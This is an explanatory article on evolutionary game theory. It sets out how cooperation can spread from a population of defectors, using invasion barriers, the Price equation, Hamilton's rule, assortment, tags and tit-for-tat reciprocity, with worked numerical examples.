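# How cooperation can evolve in a population that starts out mostly defecting

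## What does it mean for cooperation to evolve from defection?

Biologists and game theorists who study the evolution of cooperation try to explain how behaviour that helps others, but disadvantages the helper, arises and persists under natural selection. The puzzle goes back to Darwin. An animal that accepts help and gives none gets the benefit without the burden, so it should leave more offspring than neighbours that help, until helping disappears. Yet cooperation is common in nature. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, point out that chromosomes and many-celled organisms could not have evolved without cooperation among smaller units.

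How cooperation becomes common is a different question from how it survives once it is common. Suppose that nearly every member of a population defects, a few cooperate, and offspring behave as their parents did. Can selection make cooperation common in this population, and how many cooperators does that require at the start? Answering precisely requires a game, which sets the payoffs of each encounter, and a rule that determines how those payoffs make each behavior spread or decline.

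### Two games in which defection pays

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and the usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does, although two defectors earn 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each.

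The donation game is a Prisoner's Dilemma defined by two numbers. A cooperator loses c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves exactly c whether the partner cooperates or defects. A Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not a donation game, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

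### How payoff becomes growth

Classical game theory studies what a rational player would choose. Evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in the early 1970s, assigns each agent a fixed strategy and studies which strategies spread. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes how payoffs can make a strategy spread through reproduction or imitation. Agents can inherit their strategy, with those earning higher payoffs leaving more offspring, or they can copy others who are doing better. Neither process requires an agent to understand the game. The same equation describes how strategies spread whether agents reproduce at a rate proportional to payoff or copy a better performer with a probability proportional to the expected improvement.

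That equation is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced. For a population in which a share x cooperates, it reads

dx/dt = x (f_C − f̄)

where f_C is the average payoff of cooperators and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. In words, the share of a type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The average comes in because shares are relative: if cooperators double in number and so does everyone else, their share stays where it was. For the same reason it does no harm that some payoffs are negative. Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, shows that one can add a constant to everything that agents earn against a given type of partner without altering the dynamics at all.

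The equation makes three strong assumptions: the population is so large that luck averages out, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and no new strategies appear. Under the last assumption, a population with no cooperators (x = 0) never gains any, so mutation or migration has to supply the first ones. "Evolving from defection" therefore means starting from a small minority of cooperators, with 1% as the standard case.

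### The invasion barrier

Write π_CD for the total payoff to a cooperator that meets a defector, and likewise π_CC, π_DC and π_DD. The payoffs are totals because an encounter may last for many rounds, and "cooperator" may stand for any cooperative strategy. When there is only one round, π_CC is R, π_CD is S, π_DC is T and π_DD is P. With random meeting, an agent of either type finds a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs are

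f_C = x π_CC + (1 − x) π_CD

f_D = x π_DC + (1 − x) π_DD

The population average is f̄ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. If one puts this into the replicator equation, it becomes

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (f_C − f_D)

While both types are present, x(1 − x) is positive, so cooperators spread exactly when they earn more than defectors. The difference between them is

f_C − f_D = x (π_CC − π_DC) − (1 − x) (π_DD − π_CD)

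The bracket π_CC − π_DC is what an agent gains by being a cooperator instead of a defector when its partner cooperates. The bracket π_DD − π_CD is what it loses by being a cooperator when its partner defects. Call them the gain and the loss. Setting the difference to zero and solving for x gives

x* = (π_DD − π_CD) / [(π_CC − π_DC) + (π_DD − π_CD)]

or, more briefly, loss divided by gain plus loss. When gain and loss are both positive, x* lies between 0 and 1 and is an invasion barrier, a term that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use for the share a newcomer must exceed in order to spread. Below x* cooperators meet too many defectors and die out. Above it they meet each other often enough to take over.

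The formula can return a number even when there is no barrier, so the signs of gain and loss need checking first. If they have opposite signs, x* falls outside the range from 0 to 1 or does not exist, and one type wins from every mixed start. If both are negative, x* lies inside the range, but the population moves towards it from either side.

### Four games from the same four numbers

Swapping the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 about is enough to produce every case.

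| Game | R | S | T | P | Gain (R − T) | Loss (P − S) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Defection wins |
| Harmony game | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Cooperation wins |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Each wins from its own side of x* = 1/3 |
| Snowdrift game | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −2 | −1 | The two coexist at x* = 1/3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators earn less than defectors at every value of x, so selection reduces their share even though the population's average payoff falls as a result. That average is close to 3 when 99% cooperate, 2.25 when half do, and about 1.03 when 1% do. The decline continues because selection depends on the difference between the two types' payoffs, not on whether the population as a whole could earn more.

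In the donation game, the gain is −c and the loss is c. These sum to zero, so the formula has no solution, and defectors earn exactly c more than cooperators on average, whatever the mix. The benefit b doesn't affect this difference because, under random meeting, cooperators help cooperators and defectors at the same rate, which raises both averages equally. Raising b therefore gives cooperators no advantage unless something directs more of the help towards them. With c = 1, a population falls from 99% cooperators to 1% in about nine units of time, whether b is 2 or 2,000.

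In the harmony game, cooperating yields the higher payoff whether the partner cooperates or defects, so a single cooperator in a population of a million is enough for cooperation to start spreading.

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau, which Skyrms (2001) quotes in *The Stag Hunt*: hunters after a deer must each keep to their post, but a man who sees a hare pass within reach will go after it. A deer is worth more than a hare, but nobody can catch a deer alone. In the version in the table, a lone hare hunter does better than one of a pair because he has all the hares to himself. In Skyrms's book of the same title, a hare is worth the same whatever the others do, which simplifies the barrier. Let a hare be worth 1, a share of the deer V, and a failed deer hunt nothing. The gain is V − 1 and the loss is 1, so x* = 1/V, which falls as V rises but never reaches zero. If a share of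 the deer is worth four hares, deer hunters spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road takes work that costs c. If both shovel, they split the work. If only one shovels, that driver does all the work and both get home. Each driver does better by shovelling when the other sits and sitting when the other shovels. Doebeli and Hauert work out that the share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 40% when c is three-quarters of b. A simulation on the tutorial site EvoLudo also ends at roughly 40% cooperators, but it starts with very few defectors, so it shows cooperation falling to that level. The equations predict that a population starting with 1% cooperators would climb to the same level.

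Coexistence is a partial success at best. In the table's snowdrift game, both types earn about 1.67 at the resting point, while a population of only cooperators would earn 3. It also isn't always clear from watching animals which game they are playing. Yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to break down nearby food feed their neighbours as well as themselves, which looks like snowdrift. But Doebeli and Hauert note that when c is between b and 2b, the snowdrift payoffs become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and according to EvoLudo, researchers in the field often have trouble even ranking the payoffs. Mistaking the order of S and P changes the prediction for a rare cooperator from growth to extinction.

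The analysis so far assumes only two strategies. With three, Hofbauer and Sigmund report 33 generic patterns of movement, including some in which the population cycles without ever settling. We can't tell from a barrier calculated for one cooperative strategy against constant defection whether a third strategy could exploit the winners.

### Stable, able to invade, easy to reach

Claims that cooperation "can evolve" often run together three properties that the games above keep apart.

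One question is whether cooperation is stable once it is common. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone uses it, selection eliminates any rare alternative. A strategy meets this condition if it does better against itself than the alternative does against it, or if the two tie and it does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. Cooperation is therefore stable against defection when the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, rather than defecting, is positive, as in the stag hunt and the harmony game. Taylor and Jonker proved that, except in degenerate cases, an evolutionarily stable state is also a stable resting point of the replicator equation in continuous time. With discrete generations, a population can overshoot the resting point, and stability may fail.

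Requejo-Martínez shows that S − P is the rate at which cooperators multiply when there are hardly any of them, so they can invade when S − P is positive, as in the snowdrift and harmony games. Whether cooperators can invade is independent of whether a fully cooperative population can resist defectors, and the four games cover the four combinations. Cooperation can do both in the harmony game and neither in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the snowdrift game it can invade but cannot take over, and in the stag hunt it would hold once established but cannot spread from a handful of cooperators.

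Much of the theory offers proofs that cooperation is stable, which therefore leave open how it originates. In the stag hunt, defection is evolutionarily stable too. But evolutionary stability only means resistance to rare challengers. Hofbauer and Sigmund remark that a type can still invade an evolutionarily stable strategy if its initial share of the population is above the invasion barrier.

The remaining property is the size of the basin of attraction, the set of starting populations from which the dynamics lead to a given outcome. In *2×2 games*, Hauert (2003) describes it using the unstable point x*, which divides the line between the two end states into their basins. In the stag hunt of the table, cooperation's basin runs from one third to 1 and so covers two thirds of all possible starts. Traulsen and Hauert use the standard term "risk dominant" for the strategy with the larger basin.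 By their test, cooperation is risk dominant when π_CC + π_CD exceeds π_DC + π_DD, or equivalently when x* is below one half. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* notes that even a locally stable equilibrium may have a small basin.

A large basin for cooperation means a high chance of success only if the starting population is drawn at random from all possible mixes, with 90% cooperators as likely as 10%. A population of defectors instead starts at one end of the range, which is in defection's basin whenever there is a barrier.

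In the deer hunt with V = 20, the barrier is 5%, so cooperation's basin covers 95% of the possible starts. If only 1% of the population hunts deer at the start, each deer hunter finds a partner one time in a hundred and earns 0.2 on average, while every hare hunter earns 1. The deer hunters die out, just as they would if the basin covered only 67% of the possible starts.

Under the replicator equation, cooperators that start at 1% of the population spread only if the barrier is below 1%. A rare cooperator meets 99 defectors for every fellow cooperator, so the gain from cooperating with a cooperator has to be more than 99 times the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the deer hunt, a share of the deer would have to be worth more than a hundred hares. Repeated meetings between the same two partners can produce ratios of about that size, and in a small population luck may carry a few cooperators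 over a barrier that the replicator equation treats as absolute. The factor of 99 also assumes random meeting, and it shrinks if cooperators meet one another more often than their numbers would suggest.

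## Is it enough that cooperativeness is inherited?

Inheritance preserves whatever selection favours, and in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with random pairing, selection favours defection whatever the proportion of cooperators. If offspring copy their parents perfectly, cooperators disappear more reliably. Cooperators are at a slightly greater disadvantage in a small population than in a large one. Under the payoffs that Nowak (2006) gives in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* for a donation game among N agents, defectors lead by c + b/(N − 1) instead of c, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner. With b = 3, c = 1 and 100 agents, the lead is 1.03.

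### A graded tendency to cooperate

Perhaps the trouble lies in making cooperation all or nothing. Agents might instead inherit a tendency, so that some are slightly more helpful than others and no one takes a large risk. Let z be the probability that an agent cooperates and z′ the same probability for its partner. On average the agent pays cz and receives bz′, so its fitness is

w = w₀ − cz + bz′

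where w₀ is what it would have without the game.

Animal and plant breeders predict how a graded trait will change with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. The selection differential S is the parents' average, weighted by their numbers of offspring, minus the average of their whole generation. The response R is the change in the average from that generation to the next. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines heritability h² as the variance in breeding values divided by the total variance in the trait, where an agent's breeding value is the expected performance of its offspring. If the selected parents are 0.10 above average and h² is 0.4, the next generation's average rises by 0.04.

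The breeder's equation takes S as given. To get from the payoffs of a game to a change in the average, one needs the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 and which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives in a few lines. Suppose that type i makes up a share q_i of the parents, has trait value z_i and leaves w_i offspring, against a population average of w̄. Its share of the next generation is then q_i′ = q_i w_i/w̄. If its offspring differ from it by Δz_i on average, the mean changes by

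Δz̄ = Σ(q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ Δz_i

One sum counts the change that comes from some types leaving more offspring than others, and the other counts the change that comes from offspring not resembling their parents. In statistical notation this is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is positive when agents with a high z leave more offspring than agents with a low one.

Now apply the equation to the breeding value A, the inherited part of z. Assume that parents pass A on without bias, which makes the last term zero, and that the rest of z is luck and circumstance that average out. The mean of z then changes by as much as the mean of A:

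w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, A) = −c Cov(z, A) + b Cov(z′, A)

By the definition of heritability, Cov(z, A) is h²Var(z). The other covariance is r h²Var(z), where r measures how far a partner's breeding value lies above average for each unit that the agent's own does. Putting these in gives

w̄Δz̄ = h²(rb − c)Var(z)

In *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications*, McGlothlin, Wolf and colleagues (2014) reach the same condition, rb > c. They point out that biologists can estimate −c and b in the wild by regressing an animal's fitness on its own trait and its partner's trait.

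Under random pairing, r is zero and the right-hand side is −h²c Var(z), so heritability affects the size of the change but not its sign. If average fitness is 10, c is 1 and cooperativeness has a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean falls by 0.0005 in a generation when the trait is half heritable and by 0.001 when it is fully heritable. If offspring didn't inherit the trait at all, selection could neither lower nor raise its mean.

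The r in the formula has to measure the association between partners' inherited tendencies. Partners who grew up in the same rich patch may both be generous because food is plentiful there. Their behaviour then correlates, and selection within that generation can favour the generous. But as McGlothlin and colleagues warn, this doesn't guarantee that the next generation will be more generous.

Several assumptions went into the result. Costs and benefits add up, so that help is worth the same to a cooperator as to a defector. Transmission is unbiased. The formula also covers a single generation, since selection changes the variance it acts on, and Hill notes that exact predictions further ahead require knowledge of individual genes. The breeder's equation in its textbook form asks for still more. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, observes that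 it relies strongly on a normal distribution of genotypes among the parents. A population of defectors with a sprinkling of cooperators looks nothing like a bell curve, so the route through the Price equation is the safer one here. With two pure types and perfect inheritance, h² is 1, Var(z) is x(1 − x), and the formula becomes

w̄Δx = (rb − c) x(1 − x)

which is the replicator equation for separate generations. The variance is 0.25 when half the population cooperates and 0.0099 when 1% does. Rarity therefore slows selection about 25-fold without changing its direction.

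Some theorists distrust any argument based on the Price equation. Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield dismiss the equation as equivalent to a tautology. Frank, who had called it a tautology himself years earlier, replies that a mathematical identity can still help separate selection from everything else, and that following a population through time requires added assumptions about fitness in any framework. Both points are fair. Here the added assumption is that fitness follows w = w₀ − cz + bz′, and the conclusion about cooperation depends on that assumption being accurate.

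### How much assortment is enough

Since heritability cannot change the sign, r has to. The usual model of assortment lets each agent meet its own type with probability r and a randomly chosen agent otherwise. A cooperator then finds a cooperating partner with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)x. The gap between these two chances is r at every x, and *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* uses exactly this gap as its measure of relatedness. In the donation game the payoffs are

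f_C = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

f_D = b(1 − r)x

and the cooperators' advantage is rb − c, with no x in it. Once r exceeds c/b, cooperators spread from any starting share above zero.

With b = 3 and c = 1 the critical value is one third. The table gives average payoffs on either side of it.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator, r = 0.2 | Defector, r = 0.2 | Cooperator, r = 0.5 | Defector, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
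| 1% | −0.376 | 0.024 | 0.515 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 1.976 | 2.376 | 1.985 | 1.485 |

At r = 0.2 defectors lead by 0.4 in every row, and at r = 0.5 cooperators lead by 0.5. Under the replicator equation with r = 0.5, cooperators go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 18 units of time. If they start ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million, they take about 37 units, or about twice as long.

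*Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) describes mechanisms like this one as changes to the payoff matrix. Collecting the terms in x above shows that agents who meet assortatively behave like randomly paired agents with R = b − c, S = rb − c, T = (1 − r)b and P = 0. For r = 0.5 these payoffs are 2, 0.5, 1.5 and 0, which is a harmony game. For r = 0.2 they are 2, −0.4, 2.4 and 0, which is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the donation game, then, cooperators do worse than defectors at every frequency when r is below c/b and better at every frequency when r is above it, so starting with a larger minority of cooperators does not make up for too little assortment.

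That clean switch depends on payoffs that add up. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that when the effect of helping depends on what the partner does, a further term enters, and the condition becomes what he calls Queller's rule, after the biologist David Queller. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two cooperators who meet earn one unit less than they would if the effects simply added up, and cooperators spread when

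4r − [r + (1 − r)x] > 1

where the bracket is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates. For very rare cooperators this requires r > 1/3, and for cooperators who already make up nearly the whole population it requires r > 1/2. At r = 0.4 they grow from 1% to one third of the population and stop there.

If joint cooperation instead earns a bonus, the barrier comes back. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.2, suppose two cooperators who meet each get an extra half unit. Cooperators then lose when they make up less than 75% of the population and win above that share. With this bonus, the barrier disappears only if r is at least 2/7.

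Van Veelen adds that the rule rb > c still gives the correct direction of selection in such games, provided that one estimates b and c afresh for each population. Because b and c change as the population does, a biologist who measures them where cooperation is common may learn little about whether it could have started when it was rare.

### Relatives, neighbours and groups

Kinship is the oldest known source of assortment. Hamilton's rule, published by the biologist William Hamilton in the 1960s, states that a gene for helping relatives spreads if rb > c, where r now stands for genetic relatedness. Nowak gives r as one half for brothers and one eighth for cousins, which explains J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a brother and opposes helping a cousin. It would favour helping a cousin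 only if b exceeded 8.

Kinship works so well when cooperators are rare because its effect doesn't depend on how common the gene for cooperating is in the population. A parent with one copy of a rare gene passes it to half its offspring on average, so each offspring that carries it has an even chance of sharing it with a given sibling, whether one animal in a hundred has the gene or one in a million. The first mutant doesn't benefit, because its own siblings lack the gene, but the benefit begins with its offspring.

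Hamilton's later work, which used the Price equation, changed how biologists read his rule. According to Requejo-Martínez, assortment between altruists lets altruism evolve in the later version, and family ties are one way to produce that assortment. Anything else that brings cooperators together also works.

Fixed neighbours may help cooperation evolve. If agents interact only with the agents next to them on a network and offspring settle nearby, cooperators form clusters and help one another. Nowak reports that the condition for cooperation to evolve this way is b/c > k, where b is the benefit of cooperating, c is the cost, and k is the average number of neighbours. An agent on a square grid has four neighbours, so the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

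The condition requires a particular rule for who replaces whom. Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak derived it in 2006 under weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness. They also assumed "death–birth" updating, in which an agent dies at random and its neighbours compete for the empty site with chances that depend on their payoffs. If agents instead reproduce first, according to payoff, and each newborn replaces a random neighbour, no ratio of b to c is high enough for selection to favour cooperation.

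In simulations, too, cooperation does better when agents have fewer neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* reports that in three games cooperation fell as the average number of neighbours rose, and also when a few agents had very many neighbours and the rest had few. The paper's explanation is again assortment, since an agent with hundreds of contacts meets something close to a random sample of the population.

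Competition between groups can also favour cooperators. In the model Nowak describes, agents help others in their own group, reproduce in proportion to payoff and leave their offspring in that group. A group that reaches a maximum size may split in two, and another group then dies out. Defectors outbreed cooperators in every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. If selection is weak and splitting is rare, cooperation can evolve when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. The benefit must exceed 1.1 times the cost for a hundred groups of ten, and 11 times the cost for ten groups of a hundred.

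Cooperators can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with nine cooperators and the other with one. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 5, and each cooperator gives up 1 to provide the other nine members of its group with a total of 3, split equally. In the cooperative group, cooperators end with 6.67 and the lone defector with 8. In the other group, the lone cooperator ends with 4 and the defectors with 5.33. The cooperators' share falls from 90% to 88% in the first group and from 10% to 8% in the second. But the first group leaves 68 offspring and the second 52, so the share of cooperators across both groups rises from 50% to 53%.

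Dividing a population into groups does not achieve this by itself. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) shows that, for weak selection in a game like this one, the change in the share of cooperators is proportional to p(1 − p)(BR − C), where p is their share and

R = (nF_ST − 1)/(n − 1)

Here F_ST is the fraction of the variation in cooperation that lies between groups. In the example it is 0.64, which makes R equal to 0.6. If groups form at random, they differ only by chance. F_ST is then 1/n, R is zero, and cooperators lose just as they would in one big population. For rare cooperators to benefit, something has to concentrate them, such as founding each group from a single family. In Nowak's model, rare splitting concentrates them because most groups have time to become all one type before they divide.

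Biologists disagree about whether these are separate mechanisms. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* argues that spatial clustering differs from group selection, because clusters do not compete as units, and from kin selection, which in the paper's account depends on recognising kin. The distinction matters for working out which process shaped a given species, but it matters less for the fate of a rare cooperator, which in each case depends on how much of its help reaches other cooperators and whom their offspring displace. Repeated play, in which small clusters of reciprocators can prosper, needs a separate calculation because reciprocators adjust their behaviour to their partners'.

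### Recognisable tags and the secret handshake

Cooperators would not need to live near one another if they could recognize one another. Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Such a gene would produce assortment even among strangers.

The economist Arthur Robson worked out in 1990 how a signal could let cooperators take over a population of defectors. Suppose everyone defects and nobody uses some harmless signal. A mutant appears that gives the signal, cooperates with anyone who returns it and defects against everyone else. Robson called this the secret handshake. The mutant earns P against the old defectors, just as they do against each other, so the loss in the barrier formula is zero. It earns R against another mutant, and R − P is positive, so the barrier is zero even with random pairing and a single round.

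Handshakers face no barrier when signalling is free, but they grow slowly while rare because they gain only when they meet each other. Under the replicator equation with b = 3 and c = 1, they go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 54 units of time, three times as long as with assortment of 0.5. Starting from one in a million, they take about 500,000 units to reach 99%. If the signal reduces its sender's payoff by e, handshakers can spread only when their share of the population exceeds e/(b − c), which is 1% when e is 0.02.

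Handshakers face a worse problem once they have spread, because another mutant can give the signal and then defect. This impostor collects b from handshakers without bearing c, so in a population of the two types it always earns exactly c more than they do, just as a defector out-earns cooperators in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Impostors go from 1% to 99% in about nine units of time, a fraction of the time handshakers took to spread. Everyone then gives the signal and defects, so the signal no longer identifies cooperators. A new mutant with an unused signal can begin another round. How often such a population cooperates depends on how quickly new signals arise compared with new impostors.

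The handshake works for as long as it does because agents inherit the signal and the behaviour together. *Emergence of cooperation in heterogeneous population* (Escobedo and Laruelle, 2013) models a population without that link. The model draws on an experiment in which researchers marked some domestic fowl on the back of the neck, where a bird could see the mark on others but not on itself. In the model, each newborn gets a mark or not at random, whatever strategy it inherits. Agents can treat marked and unmarked partners differently, but the presence or absence of a mark doesn't indicate whether a partner is a cooperator. In a game where the benefit arises only if both partners cooperate, cooperation still spreads only if its frequency exceeds c/b, the same threshold as without marks.

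Escobedo and Laruelle also cite a simulation by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in which agents donated to those with similar tags and cooperation emerged without any memory of past encounters. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt soon objected that the agents could not refuse to help a partner whose tag was identical to their own. That rule excludes impostors, which carry the tag but don't help, and impostors are what destroy the secret handshake. Tags are a convincing way to start cooperation, but they sustain it poorly unless they are hard to fake. Agents that can inspect a partner's decision rule are much harder to fool than agents that see only a tag.

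### When helping a neighbour creates a rival

Limited dispersal looks like the most dependable source of assortment, since it needs no recognition and so impostors have nothing to imitate. Offspring stay close to their parents, so neighbours tend to be relatives. Hamilton thought this would favour altruism. The objection is that relatives who stay together also compete for the same food and nesting sites. If helping a neighbour lets it raise more young, those young may crowd out the helper's own, or those of other relatives nearby.

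The cost of crowding is easy to add to Hamilton's rule. One act of help creates b − c extra offspring overall. If the population cannot grow, each of them displaces someone else. Let a be the fraction of the displaced who are neighbours, related to the helper by r. Help is then favoured only if

rb − c − ar(b − c) > 0

When a = 0, the last term is zero and the condition reduces to Hamilton's rule. When a = 1, the benefit cancels and the left side becomes −c(1 − r), which is negative however large b is. In 1992 Peter Taylor found this cancellation in a model of a population divided into patches, where all adults die after breeding. Less dispersal made neighbours more closely related but increased the competition between them by just as much, so the rate of dispersal dropped out of the condition. The same cancellation happens on networks when newborns replace random neighbours, which is why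 no ratio of b to c makes selection favour cooperation there.

Competition among relatives exactly cancels the benefit of helping them only when competition is as local as the help, and in many life cycles it isn't. For b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, selection favours helping as long as fewer than half of those displaced are neighbours. Under death–birth updating, the agents that compete for an empty site are mostly not next to each other, so a cooperator mostly helps agents other than its immediate rivals. Young that travel before they settle, especially with their siblings, can keep the help among relatives while competing with strangers.

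In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, moving agents gather into groups. Reproduction is global and offspring scatter at random, so local crowding cannot cancel the benefit of cooperation. When r is calculated from the groups that form, cooperators increase whenever rb > c, as the simple rule predicts.

*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback* finds that cooperators also do better in sparse populations, because they meet fewer defectors by chance and are more closely related to their partners. It cites field evidence that relatedness among Australian mountain possums falls as tree dens become more plentiful. This evidence bears only on relatedness. Scarce dens may keep possum families together, but they also give relatives something to fight over. A high r measured in the field therefore cannot show that selection favours helping unless someone also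 measures who loses a den when a neighbour's young survive.

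## How many reciprocators does it take to overturn a population of defectors?

Cooperators can direct their help towards one another without kinship, tags or clusters if the same two agents meet repeatedly and each can react to what the other did. The simplest way to react is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It became famous through a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980. It came first among 14 entries in games of 200 rounds (Malik, 2020, *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). But people had designed the other entries to score well, so its win doesn't show that tit-for-tat could spread among agents that always defect (ALLD).

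### A dilemma with two stable outcomes

Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that a pair plays another round. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, or 30 over ten rounds, and two ALLD players each earn 10. When tit-for-tat meets ALLD, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and ALLD gets 5. Each then gets 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds, so tit-for-tat earns 9 in total and ALLD earns 14.

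| Total payoff at δ = 0.9 | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| ALLD | 14 | 10 |

Against a reciprocator, reciprocating now scores 16 points more than defecting, and against a defector it scores 1 point less, so repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. The invasion barrier is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which gives x* = 1/17, or about 6% of the population. When reciprocators make up 5% of the population, they average 10.05 points to the defectors' 10.20 and die out. At 7%, they average 10.47 to the defectors' 10.28 and take over.

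At δ = 0.6, a pair plays only 2.5 rounds on average. Two reciprocators then earn 7.5 each, and two defectors earn 2.5 each. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator earns 1.5 and the defector earns 6.5. Reciprocating therefore earns 1 more than defecting against a reciprocator and 1 less against a defector, so the barrier rises to 50% of the population.

The loss stays at 1 however long the game lasts, because a defector can take advantage of tit-for-tat only once. The gain grows with the length of the game. It is 2n − 4 for an average of n rounds, which makes the barrier 1/(2n − 3). A population with 1% reciprocators therefore moves towards cooperation only if pairs play more than 51.5 rounds on average, which requires δ above 0.98. The gain falls to zero at n = 2, where δ is 0.5, because a defector then earns 6 from a tit-for-tat player, the same as another tit-for-tat player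 would. Below δ = 0.5, defectors do better even when nearly everyone else reciprocates, so no starting share of reciprocators is large enough.

Tit-for-tat can resist ALLD and still be vulnerable to other strategies. At δ = 0.6, an agent that alternately defects and cooperates earns about 7.8 against tit-for-tat, more than the 7.5 that tit-for-tat earns against itself. Tit-for-tat resists this strategy only if δ is above two thirds.

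### A cluster of reciprocators

Axelrod and William Hamilton argued in 1981 that reciprocators need not reach 6% of the population if they tend to meet one another. Suppose a few reciprocators form a cluster so small that the average defector practically never meets a member. A member that has a proportion p of its interactions inside the cluster earns 30p + 9(1 − p), while defectors earn 10 from one another. The members do better when 21p > 1, which means that more than 1/21 of their interactions (just under 5%) are with each other.

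This number differs from 1/17 because of what the defectors earn. Under random pairing, reciprocators who make up a share x of the population also make up that share of the defectors' encounters, and a defector earns 14 from each of them instead of 10. Reciprocators have to overcome that bonus as well as their own losses. A negligibly small cluster gives defectors no noticeable bonus. Also, 1/17 is a share of the population, while the cluster's threshold is a share of each member's encounters, which a cluster of a hundred could exceed in a population of a million.

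Assortment and numbers can also share the work. With assortment r, the barrier at δ = 0.9 is

x* = (1 − 21r) / [17(1 − r)]

which falls just below 1% when r is 0.04. In a single round of the same game, very rare cooperators needed r above one third. Ten rounds on average reduce that requirement sevenfold.

Many vertebrates live in groups whose members are slightly related, yet reciprocity among them is very rare, as Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) point out in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*. If so little assortment is enough, reciprocity ought to be common in nature. The calculation shows that a cluster can overturn defection once some agents play tit-for-tat and meet the same partners often enough. It doesn't explain how agents come to recognise partners and remember what they did, and the model assumes that having those abilities doesn't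 lower an agent's payoff.

### Cooperators who never retaliate

Tit-for-tat is not the only strategy that does well among reciprocators. An agent that always cooperates earns just as much there. Malik, drawing on a book by the mathematician Karl Sigmund, sets reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and defectors against one another in a repeated donation game. Let y be the share of reciprocators and v the share of defectors. Per round, a defector earns c − δby more than an unconditional cooperator does, and a reciprocator earns δcv more. Putting these payoffs into the replicator equation gives

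dy/dt = yv[δ(b − c)y − c(1 − δ)]

As long as there are defectors, then, reciprocators spread when

y > c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)]

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, reciprocators can take over a population of defectors once they make up more than 1/18 of it, or 5.6%. Malik's text puts this threshold at c/b, or 33%, but the payoffs in his matrix give 5.6%.

The condition does not depend on the share of unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators raise what defectors earn, but they themselves earn less than reciprocators, and the two effects cancel in the population average. A population with 5% reciprocators and 20% unconditional cooperators therefore ends in defection, whereas one with 6% reciprocators and no unconditional cooperators ends in cooperation, even though it starts with fewer cooperators in total.

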